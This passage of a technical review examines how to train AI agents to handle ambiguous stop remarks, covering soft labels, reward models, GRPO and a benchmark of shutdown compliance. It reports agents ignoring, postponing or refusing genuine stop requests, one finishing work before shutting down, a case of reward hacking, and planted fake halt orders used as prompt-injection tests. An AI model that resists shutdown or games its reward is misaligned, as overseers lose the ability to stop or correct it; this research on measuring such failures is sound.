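Label smoothing doesn't require a panel of annotators, but none of the five strengths Kohli tried made the model noticeably better than forced labels at identifying divisive items, and the stronger settings made it slightly worse. Heavy smoothing matched the votes better than soft labels did on the most divisive third of the items, but on the clearest third its error was more than twice that of soft labels.

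Label smoothing gives every remark whose majority label is "continue" the same target for halting, so no smoothing strength can separate "maybe stop?" from "looks good, carry on". With two possible answers and a strength of 0.1, the target is 0.05, so the agent should carry on after all of these remarks, including "maybe stop?". At a strength of 0.3, the target is 0.15, which is above the threshold, so the agent should halt after all of them, including "looks good, carry on".

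Another simple correction is to add a fraction of a vote to each answer before calculating the shares, so that a small panel never produces a share of exactly zero. In Kohli's experiment, this made ten votes match the full distribution almost as well as 100, though it did not significantly help the model identify divisive items. When the threshold is low, the added fractions can make the agent halt even if no annotator voted for it. With half a vote added to each side, three unanimous votes for "continue" give a halting share of 0.5 / 4, or 0.125, and the agent would halt. With five votes the share is 0.083, and with twenty it is 0.024. A developer with a small panel should add less to the "halt" side, in line with how rare halt votes are overall.

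### Rewarding a model for matching the votes

Forced labels can do more damage in reinforcement learning. In the *SHALA-LLM* experiments, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on ChaosNLI and measured how far its stated probabilities were from the annotators' votes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.375 before training. A reward that favoured the majority label increased it to 0.477, while a reward for matching the votes reduced it to 0.181. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 69.9% with the majority reward and to 76.8% with the matching reward, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that the majority reward moved the model's probabilities further from the votes.

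The advantage was much smaller for emotions in recorded speech, where each clip had 5 to 12 annotators. The distance was 0.640 before training, 0.580 with the majority reward and 0.544 with the matching reward. Stop remarks probably resemble the speech data more than the inference data, since labelling them also involves guessing a speaker's state of mind and they would rarely get 100 votes each.

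Wu and colleagues also multiplied each reward by the amount of disagreement among the annotators, to give contested items more influence. This weighting probably does less than they intended. All of the model's responses to an item get the same weight, so the weight almost entirely cancels out when GRPO divides the rewards by their spread within the group. The exception is unanimous items, which have a weight of zero and so earn no reward whatever the model answers. Adding the weighting reduced the distance only from 0.192 to 0.181, although accuracy rose by about 3 points. For an agent, the weighting would remove the training signal from remarks like "stop now", where annotators all agree and a missed stop is hardest to excuse.

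Other parts of a model's training can affect how it handles disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested models on three annotation tasks. Some had been trained to reason using rewards for answers that a program can check. Reasoning made these models significantly worse at predicting disagreement when annotators' opinions varied widely, but step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human preferences. Coding agents often learn from checkable rewards, such as whether the software passes its tests, so developers should check whether reasoning makes an agent too sure of what a hesitant user meant.

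### Reward models and divided votes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models favoured one response over another about as strongly when annotators had disagreed about the pair as when they had agreed. The study used two datasets of paired responses to ordinary chat requests, and annotators had disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. If annotators split evenly over whether an agent should have continued after "maybe stop?", a reward model trained on their choices should give halting and continuing similar scores, but these results suggest it may not.

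Training on every annotator's vote lowered the model's confidence on agreed pairs as well as divided ones, from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs in one dataset, so a small gap between scores still didn't distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues gave models one pair of each kind and measured how often they could tell which was divided. Guessing would score 0.5, and the standard reward models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

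Models that predict a range of opinions for each response did better than those that predict a single score. The proposed versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65. One of them was as accurate as a standard model at predicting which response people preferred, while the best at spotting divided pairs lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy. Even a score of 0.65 would leave many contested stop remarks undetected.

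*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains why soft votes are not enough for a standard reward model. Such a model turns the gap between two responses' scores into a probability that people prefer the first response. A 60–40 split corresponds to a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Because the model gives each response only a single score, it can't distinguish a split where everyone thinks the responses are nearly equal, as with two similar progress messages, from one where people disagree sharply, as they might about whether to halt.

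When a model has a second output for the spread of opinion, comparisons alone can't determine how large the spread should be, because doubling every score and every spread leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by also labelling each response as above or below two fixed levels of quality. If 84% of people would put a response above −1 and 16% would put it above +1, its average score must be about 0 and its spread about 1.

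This method improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With one set of training data, accuracy was up to 82.1%, compared with 71.7% for a standard model trained on soft votes. Some of the gain may simply come from the quality labels, which other AI models produced and the standard model did not have.

The comparison between soft votes and majority labels was less one-sided. With the same training data, the majority-label model was more accurate on RewardBench, at 75.9%, but less accurate on a second test, at 57.1% against 59.3% for soft votes. The difference was clearer when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train another language model. Training with the majority-label reward model soon led to reward hacking, in which the language model's score keeps rising while a stronger reward model rates its responses as getting worse. Training with the soft-vote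 reward model did not show the same rapid decline. This difference matters more for an agent than a few points on a benchmark, because a reward model that overestimates how likely users are to want the work to continue can train the agent to ignore hesitant remarks.

*ResponseRank* (2025) tried two ways of turning annotators' agreement into soft labels for a standard reward model, and concluded that soft labels can be hard to use effectively.

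Language models that act as judges have a related bias against asking for clarification. Zhang and colleagues examined a judge's scores for responses to unclear requests. Responses that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. In a separate benchmark, the judge marked the model that asked for clarification as the loser in five of six contested cases. If a developer used such a judge to reward an agent, training could discourage the agent from pausing to ask what "maybe stop?" meant, even where asking has the lowest expected cost.

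### From matching votes to choosing an action

None of these models had to halt a task, and the tests counted errors in both directions equally. Most of the measures give better scores to predictions closer to the votes, but closeness only roughly indicates how well an agent would act. Suppose the vote share for a remark is 0.12, which is also the probability that the user wants a halt, and halting has the lower expected loss whenever that probability is above 0.1. A prediction of 0.09 is closer to the vote share than a prediction of 0.30, but only the prediction of 0.30 would lead the agent to halt.

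Such near misses do little harm, though. In that example, the expected cost is 1.08 for continuing and 0.88 for halting. A model that outputs 0.05 when the probability is 0.4 does much more harm, because the agent then continues even though the expected cost is six times that of halting. Moving a model's probabilities closer to the votes should mostly prevent such large errors, so the results are encouraging for stop remarks if the votes reflect what speakers want.

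Ambiguous stop remarks may still be harder to learn from than the items in these experiments, because the meaning of "hmm, wait" may depend on the last fifty commands, while a photograph or a pair of sentences contains nearly everything an annotator needs. Kohli also used only small text classifiers and leaves open whether the results hold for the kind of language model that runs an agent.

### Whether soft labels preserve annotators' mistakes

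A reasonable objection to soft labels is that they include careless votes as well as thoughtful ones. Plank calls separating annotation errors from real variation an open challenge.

The objection is strongest for remarks that are not ambiguous. Suppose annotators answer at random 30% of the time and read the remark correctly otherwise. For "looks good, carry on", 15% of the votes will be for "halt", which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the agent would halt unnecessarily. A majority of five such annotators would get this remark right 97% of the time. For "maybe stop?", the same carelessness would raise the share of "halt" votes only from 0.4 to 0.43. A low halting threshold therefore makes soft labels vulnerable to careless votes on harmless remarks, which are also the most common kind.

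Developers can measure annotators' carelessness and correct for it. Peterson and colleagues showed annotators an obvious image after every 20 images and excluded the 14 of 2,571 annotators who got fewer than 75% of the obvious ones right. Plain remarks such as "stop now" and "thanks, carry on" could serve the same purpose. If a developer used them to find that 30% of answers were random, the developer could subtract 0.15 from each vote share and divide by 0.7, which would correct a share of 0.15 to 0 and a share of 0.43 to 0.4.

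The usual statistical tools for estimating annotators' reliability are less suitable because they assume each item has one true label. Kohli warns that they erase split votes along with the mistakes. It is safer to estimate reliability from the unambiguous remarks and leave the votes on ambiguous ones unchanged.

There is also evidence that soft labels can help when a single right answer exists. In *Don't waste a single annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built soft labels partly from annotators' stated confidence and second choices. The resulting classifiers performed better and were better calibrated, even when tested against single labels. If an annotator marks "maybe stop?" as "continue" but is only 60% sure, a single label would lose that uncertainty.

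Mistakes also seem to explain only part of the disagreement about how an AI model should respond. Zhang and colleagues sampled response pairs that annotators disagreed on and found errors in the responses in 14% of the pairs from one dataset and 24% from the other. Annotators may have missed these errors or weighed them differently. Disagreements over how long the response should be were more common, at 38% and 44%.

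*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared models trained on a dataset's original labels, on the majority of a new set of votes, and on soft labels from those votes. This separates the benefit of correcting labels from the benefit of keeping the split of votes. On images that people agreed about, the new majority labels alone raised the accuracy of two networks by 9 and 14 percentage points in one dataset, and soft labels added another 6 or 7. In five comparisons on images that people disagreed about, the new majority labels changed accuracy by less than 2 points, while soft labels added between about 1 and 6. This suggests checking plain stop remarks for labelling errors first and keeping the split of votes on hesitant ones.

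## Experiments that weight one kind of error more than the other

A model can match annotators' votes closely and still miss too many stop requests for the work it is doing. One possible remedy is to give missed stops more weight in training, by multiplying the loss on some examples or making some rewards larger than others. In experiments on related tasks, these weights often had little effect. When reinforcement learning did change behaviour, it mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

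### Weights taken from the annotators' votes

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, by Kang and Mussmann, treats a mistake as more serious the more the annotators agreed. If an item has y votes for one label and n for the other, the method computes

log((y + 1) / (n + 1)).

The sign of the log ratio determines the label, and its size is the weight given to an error on that item. Adding 1 to each vote count keeps the weight finite when the vote is unanimous. A 10–0 vote gives log 11, or 2.40, and a 4–6 vote gives log(5/7), or −0.34, so a mistake on the divided item counts about one seventh as much as a mistake on the unanimous one.

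Kang and Mussmann score a classifier by its normalized excess cost, which is the total cost of the items it gets wrong divided by the total cost of all items. This equals the ordinary error rate if every item has the same cost. On a dataset of 1.8 million online comments labelled for toxicity, a simple classifier based on word frequencies got 5.3% of comments wrong, but its normalized excess cost was 1.8%. Most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators had disagreed about.

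That discount makes sense if either label is defensible for a divided comment, but for stop remarks it could hide the most serious errors. "Looks good, carry on", with ten votes for "continue", would count seven times as much as "maybe stop?". In the file deletion example, however, continuing after "maybe stop?" has an expected cost of 3.6, while a needless halt after "looks good" has a cost of 1. The majority label for "maybe stop?" is also "continue", so an agent that kept deleting after every such remark would score perfectly on them.

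Kang and Mussmann let developers replace the vote-based error costs with known ones. With weights based on expected costs, a unanimous stop request gets 9, "maybe stop?" gets 3 and a unanimous "continue" gets 1. Kang and Mussmann also warn that giving less weight to errors on divided items can excuse poor performance for groups underrepresented among the annotators. This could affect people who soften their orders out of politeness, because annotators would split on their remarks and the score would then give less weight to the agent's mistakes on them.

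The choice of score can also change which model looks best. On the toxicity data, model rankings by normalized excess cost and by F2 were almost uncorrelated (0.02). F2 is a standard score that puts extra weight on finding the rarer class, which in this data tended to contain the more disputed comments. Real stop requests may also be rarer and more disputed than harmless remarks, so a developer worried about missed stops should report the rate of missed stops directly.

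Kang and Mussmann found that training with vote-based weights did not reliably help, even by their own score. Weighting lowered the normalized excess cost from 4.2% to 3.6% for images of injured turkeys, raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% for photographs of wild and cultivated plants, and barely changed it for toxicity. When they trained the whole network on the plant photographs instead of only a final layer, weighting helped slightly. None of the other methods they tried, including adjusting the decision threshold, helped consistently. Focal loss, which concentrates training on the items a model is unsure of, made the classifiers put nearly everything in one class at stronger settings.

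Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting helps when a model can predict from the input which items are costly. In artificial data they built to have this property, weighting cut the normalized excess cost by a fifth. If they are right, weighting may help with agents, because the cost of a missed stop depends largely on what the agent is doing, which the agent has a record of.

### Why weights can fade during training

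Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, offer an earlier explanation for weak results like these. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, counting mistakes on one class up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. The weights affected the networks' decisions early in training, but the effect faded. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images a network labelled as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed with each other about as often as networks differing only in their random starting point.

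Weights matter most when a model has to get some training examples wrong, because they determine which ones. A large network can get every example right, then keep lowering its loss on all of them by making its scores more extreme. For simple linear networks, theorists proved that the boundary between the classes eventually depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in deep networks.

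Developers usually stop fine-tuning a language model well before the effect of the error weights disappears. They typically fine-tune BERT, the language model in Byrd and Lipton's text experiment, for three or four passes through the training data, but with the more extreme weights its decisions took over 100 passes to settle. A short run should therefore keep some of the effect, though how much depends on when training stops. A developer who trains an agent for longer to improve its coding could weaken its response to stop remarks without changing the error weights.

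The weights still made little difference when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, and the networks could still fit the flipped labels. An agent could also memorize the forced label of each ambiguous remark, since every remark comes with a different task history. A cost-weighted soft label should avoid this problem, because an agent that memorizes it also learns the effect of the cost.

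L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters in the network, restored some of the effect. Removing examples of one class also had a clear and lasting influence on the networks' decisions. A developer could therefore drop some "continue" examples instead of weighting the "halt" ones, but would then have to correct the agent's probabilities, as with the rebalanced tumour data.

### Separating sensitivity from readiness to halt

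An agent may start catching more stop requests because it recognizes them better, or because it now halts more readily at everything. Signal detection theory provides a way to tell these apart. Let I be the share of real stop requests after which the agent halts, and B the share of other remarks after which it halts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

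sensitivity: d' = z(I) − z(B)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(I) + z(B)].

A higher d' means the agent tells the two kinds of remark apart better, and a higher c means it halts less readily. The agents in this table differ only in their criterion, c.

| Agent | Halts after real stop requests | Halts after other remarks | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
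| Ready | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |

The last agent has the best figure in the second column, but that column alone doesn't show how well an agent recognizes stop requests. An agent with a d' of 3 and a criterion of 0 would halt after 93% of real requests and 7% of other remarks, which is better than the balanced agent in both columns.

The formulas assume that the strength of the evidence for a stop request varies by the same amount in both kinds of remark. If it doesn't, a change of criterion can look like a change in sensitivity. Estimates of d' are also unreliable when either share is close to 0% or 100%, because one or two remarks can then change the estimate a lot.

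### Voice models that must stop talking or carry on

The closest measured analogue to halting an agent comes from voice models that listen while they speak. These models should stop when the user interrupts with "wait, what about the price?" and keep talking through a backchannel such as "uh-huh". But wrongly stopping or continuing speech usually does less harm than wrongly stopping or continuing a task. The test remarks also fall into fixed categories, so none is treated as ambiguous in the way that "maybe stop?" is.

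Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, trained four open voice models on recorded interruptions and backchannels. A response was correct if the model stopped within two seconds of an interruption, or kept talking for two seconds after a backchannel began. Correct responses earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so both kinds of error carried the same penalty.

They first used standard GRPO, in which the model produced 16 responses to the same remark and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. They then tried their own method, window likelihood, which calculates the chance of stopping directly from the model's probabilities. If the model makes three decisions within the two seconds and has a 0.2 chance of stopping at each, it stops with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Training raises the log probability of the correct outcome.

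| Model | Training | Stops on interruptions | Stops on backchannels | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lychee-FD | Before | 85% | 51% | 1.04 | −0.53 |
| Lychee-FD | GRPO | 61% | 0.3% | 2.86 | 1.14 |
| Lychee-FD | Window likelihood | 96% | 13% | 2.87 | −0.30 |
| MiniCPM-o | Before | 17% | 10% | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| MiniCPM-o | GRPO | 92% | 35% | 1.80 | −0.51 |
| MiniCPM-o | Window likelihood | 81% | 0.3% | 3.46 | 0.84 |
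| BayLing | Before | 76% | 80% | −0.12 | −0.76 |
| BayLing | GRPO | 5% | 5% | 0.01 | 1.65 |
| BayLing | Window likelihood | 96% | 22% | 2.46 | −0.48 |
| Freeze-Omni | Before | 12% | 38% | −0.88 | 0.75 |
| Freeze-Omni | GRPO | 0.3% | 0% | −0.06 | 2.62 |
| Freeze-Omni | Window likelihood | 26% | 9% | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Window likelihood reduced both errors on all four models, while standard GRPO reduced one and increased the other on Lychee-FD, MiniCPM-o and BayLing. After GRPO, BayLing and Freeze-Omni almost never stopped. A restricted form of GRPO that adjusted only decisions made inside the two-second window reduced both errors on MiniCPM-o, which then stopped for 67% of interruptions and 3% of backchannels.

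On Lychee-FD, GRPO seems to have raised sensitivity (d') as much as window likelihood did. But GRPO's false-stop rate of 0.3% is based on a single false stop in 300 backchannels. Hu and colleagues also show that a change of criterion alone could explain the higher d' if the equal-variation assumption fails.

Whether GRPO improved Lychee-FD depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. Suppose 40 of every 100 remarks are interruptions. If both errors have a weight of 1, the weighted total is 36 before training, 16 after GRPO and 9 after window likelihood. If a missed interruption has a weight of 9, like a missed stop in the file deletion example, and the other error keeps a weight of 1, the totals are 83, 140 and 22. GRPO would then have made the model considerably worse, even though the model's score on the benchmark's main measure rose from 63 to 76.

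The missed interruptions were also concentrated where they would matter most for an agent, in requests to wait such as "I'm busy, talk later", one of the benchmark's five categories. After GRPO, Lychee-FD stopped for only 36% of these requests, down from 82%, though it still stopped for 78% of follow-up questions. Window likelihood raised the figure for requests to wait to 92%. On MiniCPM-o, however, the figure was only 55% with window likelihood, compared with 84% with GRPO. A developer testing an agent should therefore report results for plain stop requests separately from other interruptions.

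Hu and colleagues also tested two models that the research lab Kyutai had trained with GRPO and released. One of them, Moshika, stopped on 47% of interruptions and 27% of backchannels before the training, and on 59% and 41% after it. Its d' barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.47, while its criterion fell from 0.34 to 0. Kyutai's training had made the model more likely to stop but no better at distinguishing interruptions from backchannels.

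### Why GRPO can shift the criterion

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. If a model has a 2% chance of stopping for an interruption, all 16 responses in a group will miss it 72% of the time, and the model gets no correction for one of its worst errors. Hu and colleagues found that the share of training remarks producing groups with uniform rewards rose from 56% to 81% during Lychee-FD's training.

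GRPO also pushes the model hardest on remarks that the model is unsure about. Let S be the probability that the model stops within the window. Hu and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives the strength of this push on the model's general readiness to stop, assuming one decision per window.

| Method | Push toward stopping after an interruption | Push toward carrying on after a backchannel |
|---|---|---|
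| Window likelihood | 1 − S | S |
| GRPO with a large group | √(S(1 − S)) | √(S(1 − S)) |
| Maximizing expected reward directly | S(1 − S) | S(1 − S) |

With window likelihood, the push toward the correct action equals the probability of an error. With GRPO, the push is greatest when the probability of stopping, S, is 0.5, whichever action is correct. Suppose a model stops for 5% of interruptions and 30% of backchannels. It misses nearly every interruption, so it should become more likely to stop. Window likelihood pushes it toward stopping with a strength of 0.95 and toward carrying on with a strength of 0.3. GRPO pushes it toward stopping with a strength of only 0.22 and toward carrying on with a strength of 0.46, so the model becomes even less likely to stop.

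This explanation has mixed support. When Hu and colleagues applied the formula to their training records, it predicted the right direction for Lychee-FD, almost no change for BayLing and the wrong direction for Freeze-Omni. The comparison between the methods is also not entirely fair to GRPO. Window likelihood trained on 8 to 16 times as many different remarks and included extra timing terms on all four models, while GRPO ran with settings carried over from window likelihood.

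GRPO also cancels out unequal penalties for errors, much as it cancelled the disagreement weights in *SHALA-LLM*. A clear stop request has only two possible rewards, one for stopping and one for carrying on. Once training subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, a missed stop has the same effect on training whether its reward was −1 or −9.

The costs still matter if they determine which action earns the higher reward, as they do for "maybe stop?". Window likelihood would also respond to a weight on clear requests. If both kinds of remark were equally common in training, multiplying its loss on interruptions by 9 would make the two pushes balance when the rate of false stops was nine times the rate of missed stops. Hu and colleagues used equal costs throughout, so they did not test this prediction.

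Rewarding a whole response for one decision can have side effects. Standard GRPO adjusted every decision in a response, including when to start talking. After this training, Lychee-FD broke a 100-second silence in all 40 test dialogues, often by replying to remarks that nobody had made. Adjusting only the decisions made while the model was speaking removed this behaviour. Training an agent to halt by rewarding its entire sequence of actions might similarly teach it unrelated behaviours.

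In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) restrict GRPO to short windows around such moments and add a separate penalty that grows the longer the model talks over an interruption. On a test with hesitant speakers, their model gave way to the user every time, up from 65% before this training. But as Hu and colleagues point out, the study did not test whether the model keeps talking through recorded backchannels from users. The improvement may therefore come from recognizing interruptions better or from stopping more readily.

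### Deciding whether to join a conversation

In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide, after each message in a group conversation, whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking corresponds to an agent halting, since it is the rarer action and disrupts what is going on. Language models wrote the 16,000 conversations and decided when the assistant should speak, so the results show how well a trained model predicts those decisions, not how well it predicts what people would want.

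Ordinary supervised fine-tuning made the models speak too rarely. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model missed about half the moments when it should have spoken. Nama and colleagues then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an extra penalty λ for each false interruption, and small bonuses for good timing and for the right kind of contribution. In the table, d' and c are calculated from the error rates.

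| Training | Missed interventions | False interruptions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 73.1% | 0.52 | −0.88 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.4% | 1.65 | 0.88 |
| GRPO, equal rewards only | 20.1% | 21.3% | 1.63 | −0.02 |
| GRPO, full reward, λ = 0.25 | 21.8% | 19.5% | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| GRPO, full reward, λ = 0.5 | 18.6% | 22.7% | 1.64 | −0.07 |
| GRPO, full reward, λ = 1 | 19.2% | 21.4% | 1.66 | −0.04 |

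Supervised fine-tuning tripled the model's sensitivity. GRPO did not change sensitivity but shifted the criterion, which cut missed interventions by more than half and made false interruptions four to five times as common.

The mix of training examples is a more likely cause of the drop in missed interventions than the unequal rewards, which Nama and colleagues credit. The penalty λ applies to false interruptions, so it should make the model speak less, and in their own results equal rewards alone produced almost the same shift. GRPO training used batches in which speaking was right half the time, but it was right in only about 13% of the test data. Nama and colleagues cite this mismatch as one reason for the false interruptions.

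Raising λ from 0.25 to 1 had no consistent effect, as expected from GRPO's arithmetic. When silence is correct, a response earns 1 if it stays silent and incurs at most a few fixed penalties if it speaks. GRPO then divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which cancels λ.

The bonus for the right kind of contribution had a larger effect. In a single run, adding it reduced false interruptions from 20.4% to 16.5% but raised missed interventions from 20.1% to 26.2%. Sensitivity stayed at about 1.6, so the bonus also mostly traded one kind of error for the other.

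In 1,000 turns with the test set's mix, GRPO with λ at 0.5 avoids about 44 missed interventions and adds about 159 false interruptions. The trade is worthwhile only if a missed intervention is at least 3.7 times as bad as a false interruption. Since sensitivity did not change, lowering the fine-tuned model's threshold for speaking should give a similar result without reinforcement learning. Nama and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold after training as their next step, but they had not yet tested it.

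### Separate penalties for late and needless stops

*Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a voice model that talks to the user while calling software tools, for example to track an order or add an item to a shopping cart. This makes it closer to an agent than the other voice models. The training reward has separate penalties for stopping late and stopping needlessly.

| What the user does | What the model does | Penalty |
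|---|---|---|
| Interrupts | Stops within 2 seconds | 0 |
| Interrupts | Stops within 3–4 seconds | 0.3 |
| Interrupts | Stops within 5–6 seconds | 0.6 |
| Interrupts | Stops later than that | 1 |
| Gives a backchannel, or there is noise | Pauses for more than 1 second | 0.5 |
| Gives a backchannel, or there is noise | Abandons what it was saying | 1 |

A very late stop and an abandoned answer have the same penalty, so if those were the only possible errors, the model should stop when the probability p of an interruption is above 0.5. The smaller penalties for a short delay or a pause can make it better to wait for more evidence. Suppose the user's next few words will show whether they are interrupting. Talking for another 3–4 seconds before stopping has an expected penalty of 0.3p, while pausing and then resuming if necessary has an expected penalty of 0.5(1 − p). Talking on has the lower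 expected penalty until p reaches 0.625. That threshold may suit conversation, but an agent that deletes a folder every second would need much larger penalties for delay and a smaller one for pausing.

The reward also subtracts 0.3 if the model carries out a request the user has abandoned, and 0.6 for each value it uses after the user has corrected it. It adds 0.3 if the model asks only for missing information, and it penalizes unnecessary questions. A developer could extend this scheme to ambiguous stop remarks by rewarding a clarifying question when the annotators were divided and penalizing one when they agreed.

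Chen and colleagues subtract each group's average reward but do not divide by the spread, so the sizes of these penalties affect training. However, Proposition 1 implies that this approach produces even smaller updates than standard GRPO on remarks that the model almost always gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues did not test the penalties one at a time, and most of the improvement in handling interruptions came before they applied the reward. On one benchmark, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of interruptions that the model responded to from 35% to about 70%, and the share of user backchannels after which it resumed speaking from 36% to 96%. The improvement in both suggests that the fine-tuning examples raised sensitivity. After reinforcement learning, the response rate for interruptions was 66%, and the rate of resuming after backchannels stayed at 96%. On another benchmark, the response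 rate for interruptions fell from 97% after fine-tuning to 91% in the final model.

### What different weights can achieve

If an agent's sensitivity is fixed, the best a developer can do is choose the right criterion. When a share p of remarks are real stop requests, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = log[(1 − p) × F / (p × M)] / d',

where F and M are again the costs of a false halt and a missed stop. The next table applies this to 100 remarks, 40 of them real stop requests, with the file deletion costs of 1 and 9.

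| Agent | Missed stops | False halts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, balanced errors (c = 0) | 6.3 | 9.5 | 67 |
| d' = 2, best criterion (c = −0.9) | 1.2 | 27.5 | 38 |
| d' = 3, best criterion (c = −0.6) | 0.7 | 11.0 | 17 |

The agent with balanced errors has a higher error cost than one that halts after every remark, which would have a cost of 60. Moving the balanced agent's criterion lowers its error cost by more than 40%, but it makes almost three times as many false halts and becomes no better at recognizing stop requests. If users can't tolerate that many false halts, adjusting the weights again can reduce them only by bringing back missed stops.

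To reduce both errors, an agent must get better at telling the remarks apart. Better training on the same data can help, as with window likelihood, and so can more examples of what to do, as in *When2Speak* and *Duopra*. But those models were learning categories such as "interruption" and "backchannel", which are usually clear to a human listener. If careful annotators who can see everything on the screen still split four to six on "maybe stop?", the agent may need evidence that isn't on the screen, such as the user's tone of voice or answer to a question.

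## Tests of whether current agents halt too readily or too rarely

Researchers can measure how an agent responds to a stop request without knowing how its developer labelled the training data. Tests so far have used firm requests such as "stop now". An agent that misses those would probably miss "maybe stop?" as well, but an agent that obeys them could still misread the hesitant version, either by halting when the user didn't want it to or by continuing when the user wanted it to stop.

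### Firm stop requests in the middle of a task

*ShutdownMod* took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a stop request and had a model respond. It used 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and the real coding sessions in *SWE-chat*. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points per task, this made 63,000 tests.

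The model could stop, postpone stopping or refuse. It could also first ask to have the request's digital signature checked, which would prove that the request came from the trusted operator. A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or issued more task commands, which the test software blocked. With the check available, non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench without a signature or a trusted operator, collecting about 300 responses per model on each.

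| Model | SWE-bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | SWE-chat, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% |
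| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 23.0% |

The table exaggerates the effect of the check because malformed replies that neither stopped nor did any work counted as non-compliant only in the runs without it. If every response that failed to register a stop counts as non-compliant in both sets of runs, removing the check raises Qwen's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench from 26% to 47.5% and Fable 5's from 6% to 23%. DeepSeek's rate falls from 28.5% to 6.7%, possibly because it had trouble with the reply format that came with the check.

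In 77% of the failures without the check, the agent didn't postpone or refuse but just failed to stop, so a user would have had no warning that it had missed the request.

### How the wording changed the response

Without the check, agents on Terminal-Bench failed to stop after 31% of warnings that the token budget was nearly used up, even though the warnings told them to terminate immediately. (Tokens are the units of text that a model processes.) They failed to stop after 3% of messages saying that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, and after 24% of plain requests reading "Stop now, please", the wording closest to what a user might type.

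Some agents took the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi, for example, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. An agent could react the same way to a user who types "this is taking ages, maybe stop?", since the complaint about time can also be read as a request to go faster.

Responses to the plain request also varied across a wider group of 19 models, each tested on 50 SWE-bench tasks without the check. Fifteen failed to stop 10% of the time or less, but Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed 44% of the time and the small Qwen 3.5 9B failed 78%.

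On SWE-chat, with the check, the plain request had the highest non-compliance rate of the six wordings, at 2.7%. In 46% of the failures whose reasons the researchers could classify, the agent agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the command for postponing. Without those cases, the rate would be roughly 1.5%. The wording that cancelled the task had the lowest rate from all three sources, perhaps because it leaves the agent with nothing worth finishing.

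### The reasons agents gave

Another AI model sorted the explanations in the non-compliant responses. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of these responses and prioritised the task in 22%. On SWE-chat, those figures were 21% and 26%. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in just over half. The agents' explanations may not be what caused their behaviour.

Doubt about whether a stop request is genuine does not fully explain why agents fail to comply. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi confirmed a shutdown request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

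Agents may be less likely to comply with stop requests near the end of a task. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, and agents more often said they were nearly finished. But on Terminal-Bench, non-compliance was lowest at the end, so developers can't assume that agents are always most likely to miss late requests.

### When halting is the mistake

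An agent that halts at every request would score perfectly on the tests above. *ShutdownMod* tests for false halts by hiding the overseer's emergency order in material that the agent reads during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as code files and database results. This imitates prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions where an agent will find them. Halting is an error here because nobody in charge has asked the agent to stop.

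The table compares these false halts with the missed stops from the Terminal-Bench runs without the check. The middle column covers only the 50 genuine requests per model that used the same wording as the planted ones. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the false-halt rate.

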